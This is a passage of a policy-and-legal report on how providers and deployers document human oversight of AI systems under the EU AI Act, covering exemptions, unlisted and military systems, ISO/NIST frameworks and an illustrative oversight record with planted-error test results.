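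Both arguments can therefore be right about the same software. Precautions improve if a commander reserves the saved hours for verification, but review becomes nominal if the commander uses them all to process more targets. Commanders choose the number of targets per analyst and can record it, and it is easier to inspect than an officer's state of mind. An army that says its AI makes attacks more careful should be able to show, at least to its own lawyers and parliamentary overseers, that checking time per target has not fallen since it adopted the tool.

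## How providers document oversight outside the high-risk class

An army or a company can show that its reviewers have enough time and catch enough errors only if someone has documented how the review should work and what tests of it found. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to include much of this in the technical documentation. It requires far less for systems that providers have exempted under Article 6(3), and no oversight file for systems whose purpose is not on the high-risk list or is exclusively military. Any oversight records for these systems exist mostly because other laws or contracts require them or because the provider chooses to keep them.

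### Exempted systems

#### The assessment before release

A provider that considers a listed system exempt must document its assessment before the system goes on the market or into service, and must give the document to national authorities on request. In paragraph 115 of its draft guidelines, the European Commission expects the assessment to describe:

- the system's intended purpose
- why the system would normally count as high-risk
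- which exemption condition applies, and why
- why the system does not perform profiling

The vendor of a CV parser, which turns CVs into searchable records, could cover all this in two pages. The parser would normally be high-risk because recruiters use it to process job applications. But it performs a narrow procedural task, since it copies stated qualifications into fixed fields and does not rank or hide anyone. It also does not profile applicants, because it predicts nothing about them.

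Human oversight is not on the list, so the vendor does not have to state who checks the records or how often the parser misreads a CV. This gap matters because if the parser drops a forklift licence, a recruiter who searches for licence holders will never see that applicant, even though the parser made no judgement. A careful vendor would also state the parser's error rate, who corrects the records, and how an applicant can get a mistake fixed.

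The Digital Omnibus makes part of this checking easier. Under the new Article 4a, providers of any AI system may exceptionally process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias. The vendor could use such data to check whether the parser misreads the CVs of one ethnic group more often than others, although the article does not require providers to do so.

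#### Registration in the EU database

The provider must also register itself and the exempted system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed abolishing this duty, but Parliament and the Council reinstated it, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing on the negotiations. The adopted law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), instead shortens the database entry by deleting two of its nine items: the summary of the grounds for the exemption and the list of member states where the system is available.

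The parser's entry will therefore name the vendor, the product, its purpose, its status and the condition the vendor relies on, but not the vendor's reasons. The European Commission encourages deployers to check the database when they buy a system. An employer that does so will learn which exemption the vendor claims, but not whether the claim is sound. Article 6(4) gives only authorities a right to the vendor's assessment, so the employer should ask for a copy before signing the contract.

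Under Article 49(4), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the entries for police and border systems also leave out the exemption condition. These entries go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read.

#### Reclassification and fines

Article 80 lets a market surveillance authority re-examine an exemption if it has sufficient reason to think the system is high-risk. The authority applies the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it sets a deadline for the provider to meet all the high-risk requirements. The parser's vendor would then have to design and document Article 14 oversight for a product that customers already use.

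The authority can fine a provider that misses the deadline or that misclassified its system to avoid the requirements. A provider that made an honest mistake therefore gets a chance to correct it before being fined. Its assessment will be the best evidence of good faith, provided that it addresses features that cast doubt on the classification, such as the product's "best matches first" button.

Article 99(4) sets the heaviest fines that could apply here, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but the provisions it lists do not include the duties to document and register an exemption. A provider that fails to document or register a system that really is exempt seems to face only whatever penalty its member state has set under Article 99(1). Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover,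 so a provider may risk more by submitting a false assessment than by having none.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 80*, the reclassification procedure has applied since 2 August 2026. But the classification rules it enforces do not apply to Annex III uses until 2 December 2027, so authorities have nothing to reclassify yet. Once the rules apply, Article 85 will let anyone complain to the authorities. Rejected job applicants will rarely be able to do so, because employers need not tell them about an exempted system.

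#### A record that contradicts the exemption

A detailed description of oversight can undermine an exemption. Suppose a vendor sells benefits offices a tool that it has exempted from the high-risk class as preparatory, and its manual says that officials correct 12% of the tool's eligibility suggestions before they decide. The vendor includes the figure to show that officials actively review the suggestions, but it also shows that the tool makes suggestions about particular applicants and that officials leave 88% of them unchanged. Under the Commission's draft, a specific recommendation is never a preparatory task, so the manual is evidence that the tool is high-risk.

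Whether a correction is a problem depends on what the person corrects. An official who fixes a misread date or moves a document to the right folder is correcting the tool's clerical work, which fits the exemption. But if the official changes "probably not eligible" to "eligible", the tool is making judgements. A vendor whose manual describes that kind of correction can remove the function or accept the high-risk duties. Deleting only the description would leave the function in place, and an authority could still find it.

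This gives vendors with doubtful exemptions a reason not to measure how often users correct their tools, since the figures could later count against them. Authorities could weaken that incentive by treating candid records as a sign that the vendor was not trying to circumvent the rules, though Article 80 does not require them to.

### Unlisted systems

The AI Act requires no oversight record for an unlisted system. A vendor can sell a tool that summarises supplier contracts without documenting who checks the summaries, even if one wrong summary could cost a customer millions. The vendor can also admit that managers rely heavily on the summaries without affecting the tool's class, which depends on its purpose.

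Some duties still apply, including the AI literacy duty in Article 4, under which a company's measures have to take account of what its staff already know, the context of use and the people affected. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this an obligation of means, not a purely voluntary one, so the company has to make an effort but doesn't have to achieve a result. Article 4 doesn't mention records, but a company that kept none would struggle to prove that it had done anything. For the contract tool, an hour's session on typical mistakes in summaries, with a note of who attended, would be a reasonable start.

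Article 50 covers transparency, and breaches of it fall under the €15 million tier. People must know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text must mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable way, and those with products on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Systems that do not substantially alter the meaning of the user's input are exempt from marking. Vendors would be unwise to rely on this exemption for summaries, even faithful ones, because a summary leaves things out by design.

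Article 50 also gives human review a legal effect outside the high-risk class. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that the text is AI-generated, unless it has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility. For example, a city council that publishes AI-written summaries of its supplier contracts can omit the notice once an official has reviewed them and the council takes editorial responsibility. The article sets no standard for the review, so a record of who checked each text, and against which source, would help the council if anyone challenged it.

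Under Article 95, the AI Office and member states must encourage voluntary codes of conduct, which can apply some or all of the high-risk requirements to other systems. The codes they promote should have clear objectives and performance indicators, so a code could commit a vendor to following Article 14 and publishing the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. A single provider or deployer can write a code. The AI Act sets no penalty for breaking one, but a company that advertises compliance with a code it ignores may breach the rules on misleading advertising.

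Data protection law may require the most detailed document. Under Article 35 of the GDPR, the organisation that decides how to use personal data must write an impact assessment when the processing is likely to result in a high risk to people. The assessment describes the processing, its necessity, the risks and the measures against them, which can include human review. The contract tool would probably not need a full assessment, because the only personal data in supplier contracts is usually the names and contact details of signatories. A short note explaining why is enough until somebody starts using the tool to judge individual contractors.

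### Military systems

When the Act excludes a system as military, a defence ministry can still obtain an oversight record by requiring one in the purchase contract. The contract for an intelligence-fusion tool can require the vendor to disclose known failure modes, give analysts access to the images and reports behind each proposal, keep logs that the armed forces control, and support new tests after every update. It can also specify who will monitor the tool after delivery. Officials on several American projects could not identify who would do this when auditors asked. In drafting the contract, a ministry can draw on model clauses for AI purchases published in 2025 by a network of public buyers that the European Commission supports. The clauses have a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others.

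An acceptance test gives these clauses some force, because the ministry can withhold payment until the tool passes. Suppose the contract requires analysts using the tool to reject at least 80% of wrong proposals. If they reject 40 of 50 planted errors, they score exactly 80%, but their true rate could easily be lower. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 80%, the ministry would need to set the pass mark at 45 of 50.

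A safety case can connect the test to actual operations. The British military's safety standard, Defence Standard 00-056, describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Engineers have mostly written safety cases about accidents, such as an aircraft's brakes failing, but the method also suits human review. The case might claim that analysts reject at least 80% of wrong proposals because they see the original evidence and have an hour for each target, with the test results as support. It would also state its assumptions, including a limit of 50 targets a day. If headquarters ordered 200 a day, the argument would no longer hold, and the commander would have to reduce the number or repeat the test.

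The people who write and accept such a case usually both want the tool in service. Secrecy keeps outsiders from reading it, and a civilian whom the tool wrongly proposes as a target has no rights under the contract. The ministry should therefore have someone outside the project examine the case and give that person the power to delay delivery. It should also secure the right to reuse the test results, because the AI Act would apply if the software later went to a border force.

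### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

Companies that want an established structure for voluntary records usually use one of two documents. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a voluntary guide organised around governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks.

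| Subject | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | Define and allocate responsibilities for AI | Distinguish the roles of people who use AI from those who oversee it |
| Review of outputs | Guidance suggests reviewers with authority to override | Define, assess and document oversight processes |
| Information for users | Provide the documentation they need | Document the system's limits and how people will oversee its output |
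| Operation | Keep event logs at least while the system is in use | Monitor the system in use and assign responsibility for switching it off |
| Outside check | Certification by an independent body | None |

The NIST framework is more specific about oversight, and its instruction to "assess" oversight processes comes closer to requiring a test. ISO/IEC 42001 has the advantage that an auditor visits and asks to see the documents. But the certificate covers the organisation's management system, not any particular product, and a company may leave out controls with a justification. Neither document specifies how many errors a reviewer should catch. A company could hold the ISO certificate, with all roles defined and logs in place, while its managers approved contract summaries without reading them.

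Following either document also does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Under the Act, that presumption comes from following harmonised standards or common specifications, which the Commission can adopt where suitable standards are lacking. For an unlisted system, the main use of the two documents is to make sure that someone is responsible for the oversight record and keeps it up to date.

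### What published policies prove

Large AI developers already publish rules on human review. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, such as employment, credit and insurance, without human review. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI requires human supervision of automated decisions that could seriously harm people's rights in such areas. Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy specifies that a qualified professional must review output in fields including law, healthcare, finance and employment before anyone finalises it. This rule applies only when the output reaches consumers, so it does not cover a company that uses Anthropic's models to summarise contracts for its own managers. Microsoft also publishes transparency notes that describe the limitations of its AI services and advise customers on oversight.

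These documents show that the developers foresaw consequential uses and thought their models' output needed checking. They also give a developer grounds to cut off a customer that has no reviewer. They don't show that any customer reviews anything, or that the review catches errors. The policies set no minimum time per case and require no test, so a recruiter who approves a ranking in eight seconds could claim to have complied with most of them. A developer can also rarely see what happens to an output after it leaves the model.

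Such a policy may even count against the provider under the AI Act. A rule that hiring decisions need human review implies that customers may use the model for hiring. Under the Commission's draft, a provider that wants to stay outside the high-risk class has to exclude such uses consistently. Prohibiting recruitment uses therefore has a very different legal effect from allowing them only with human review.

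### A model oversight record

The following record is for an unlisted system that summarises supplier contracts. The customer is a manufacturer whose purchasing managers use the summaries to decide which contracts to renew, renegotiate or end. The company and all the figures are invented.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Summarises signed supplier contracts for purchasing managers |
| Excluded uses | Employment contracts and CVs; any assessment of individuals, including freelancers and sole traders; sending notices to suppliers automatically |
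| Who reviews what | The responsible manager checks every summary before deciding. A lawyer also reads the whole contract if it is worth more than €250,000 a year |
| Information shown | Every statement links to its clause, and the full contract opens beside the summary. A list of ten important clause types shows "not found" where the tool found nothing |
| Authority | Managers can correct or ignore a summary without asking anyone. The head of purchasing can switch the tool off for all users |
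| Time | 20 minutes per contract and at most 12 contracts a day |
| Test results | Eight managers checked 200 summaries of closed contracts, 40 of which contained a planted error. They caught 18 of 20 wrong figures or dates and 12 of 20 omissions. They wrongly changed 4 of the 160 correct summaries |
| Logs | Tool version, original summary, clauses opened, corrections, decision and reviewer. The company keeps them for two years and does not use them to appraise managers |
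| Triggers for reclassification | A new type of document, any output about an individual, a link to another AI system, or sales material that suggests an excluded use |
| Triggers for a new test | A new model, a new contract language or a higher daily limit |

#### Reading the test results

The managers caught 30 of the 40 planted errors (75%), including 90% of the wrong figures but only 60% of the omissions. Because the test had just 20 omissions, the managers' true detection rate for them could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. An omission can cost the company more than a wrong figure. For example, if the summary leaves out a clause that renews the contract automatically unless the company gives 90 days' notice, the company may have to buy the same parts for another year. The list of clause types is meant to make such omissions visible. If the vendor added the list after the test, the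 record should include that fact and a date for the next test, because the 60% rate would then come from an older version of the screen.

The record also needs to include the tool's own error rate. Suppose 6% of summaries contain a serious error, or 60 in every 1,000. Managers working as they did in the test would miss 15 of these and introduce errors into about 24 correct summaries, leaving 39 wrong. Review would reduce the number of wrong summaries by only about a third, while a manager who reads "75% caught" would expect a larger reduction.

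#### Who fills it in

The vendor can describe the purpose, the screen and its own tests, but only the customer can say who reviews the summaries and how long they have. The customer should also repeat at least a small test with its own managers. The vendor should leave these entries visibly blank for the customer to fill in, because a sentence such as "the customer ensures appropriate human oversight" wouldn't tell anyone what to do.

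#### Why excluded uses matter

The entry on excluded uses can release a vendor from having to help a customer comply with the Act. A customer that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one becomes its provider, and the original vendor normally has to help it comply. Article 25, as amended by the European Parliament and Council, lifts that duty if the vendor has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A purchasing department that ignores the exclusion could become responsible for a conformity assessment of software it did not write, with no right to the vendor's files.

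The tool would most likely become high-risk through its use on freelancers and sole traders. Annex III covers AI used for decisions on ending work-related contractual relationships, and the European Commission counts self-employed people as natural persons. The tool would remain unlisted if it advised a manager to end a contract with a steel company, but the same advice about a freelance designer could make it high-risk. A new function that judged whether a sole trader could repay an advance might come under the entry on credit scoring.

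Links to other software are a trigger because the draft guidelines treat connected components with a high-risk purpose as one system. In an example from CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), a company whose recruiter uses Microsoft's Copilot to translate or summarise CVs, and then assesses the candidates personally, remains a deployer. If the recruiting team builds an agent in Copilot Studio that scores, ranks and shortlists candidates, the company may become the provider of a high-risk system. But a summary that omits a candidate's main qualification can hurt them as much as a low score, which is a good reason to list a new type of document as a trigger even when the tool's function stays the same.

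When a trigger occurs, the company should stop the new use until someone has classified it. The existing use can continue.

### The paperwork objection

Critics can argue that voluntary records will become a formality, because no authority reads them, vendors will copy them from a template, and lawyers will remove anything that could embarrass the company in court. A polished record might do harm by persuading managers that somebody else has already checked the tool. Past human oversight policies support this worry, since governments adopted many of them without evidence that the reviewers could do the job.

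Testing also costs money, because checking 200 summaries at 20 minutes each takes 67 hours of managers' time, not counting the time needed to prepare the planted errors. A manufacturer that reviews 600 contracts a year would spend a third as much time on these checks as on the reviews themselves. A small company would do better to use the vendor's results and run a test with 20 planted errors, which is enough to expose nominal review.

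The objection is right about records that only describe. A paragraph saying that trained managers exercise independent judgement is easy to write and could be true or false of any company. The objection has less force against a record that includes a result the company would rather not publish, such as the 12 omissions out of 20, and the change that followed. A customer can repeat that test and find out whether the reported result is false. The record should also have an expiry date and name a person who can suspend the tool if the record is not renewed. A vendor that is unwilling to publish a bad result should not write a record, and should tell its customers that it has not tested whether review works.
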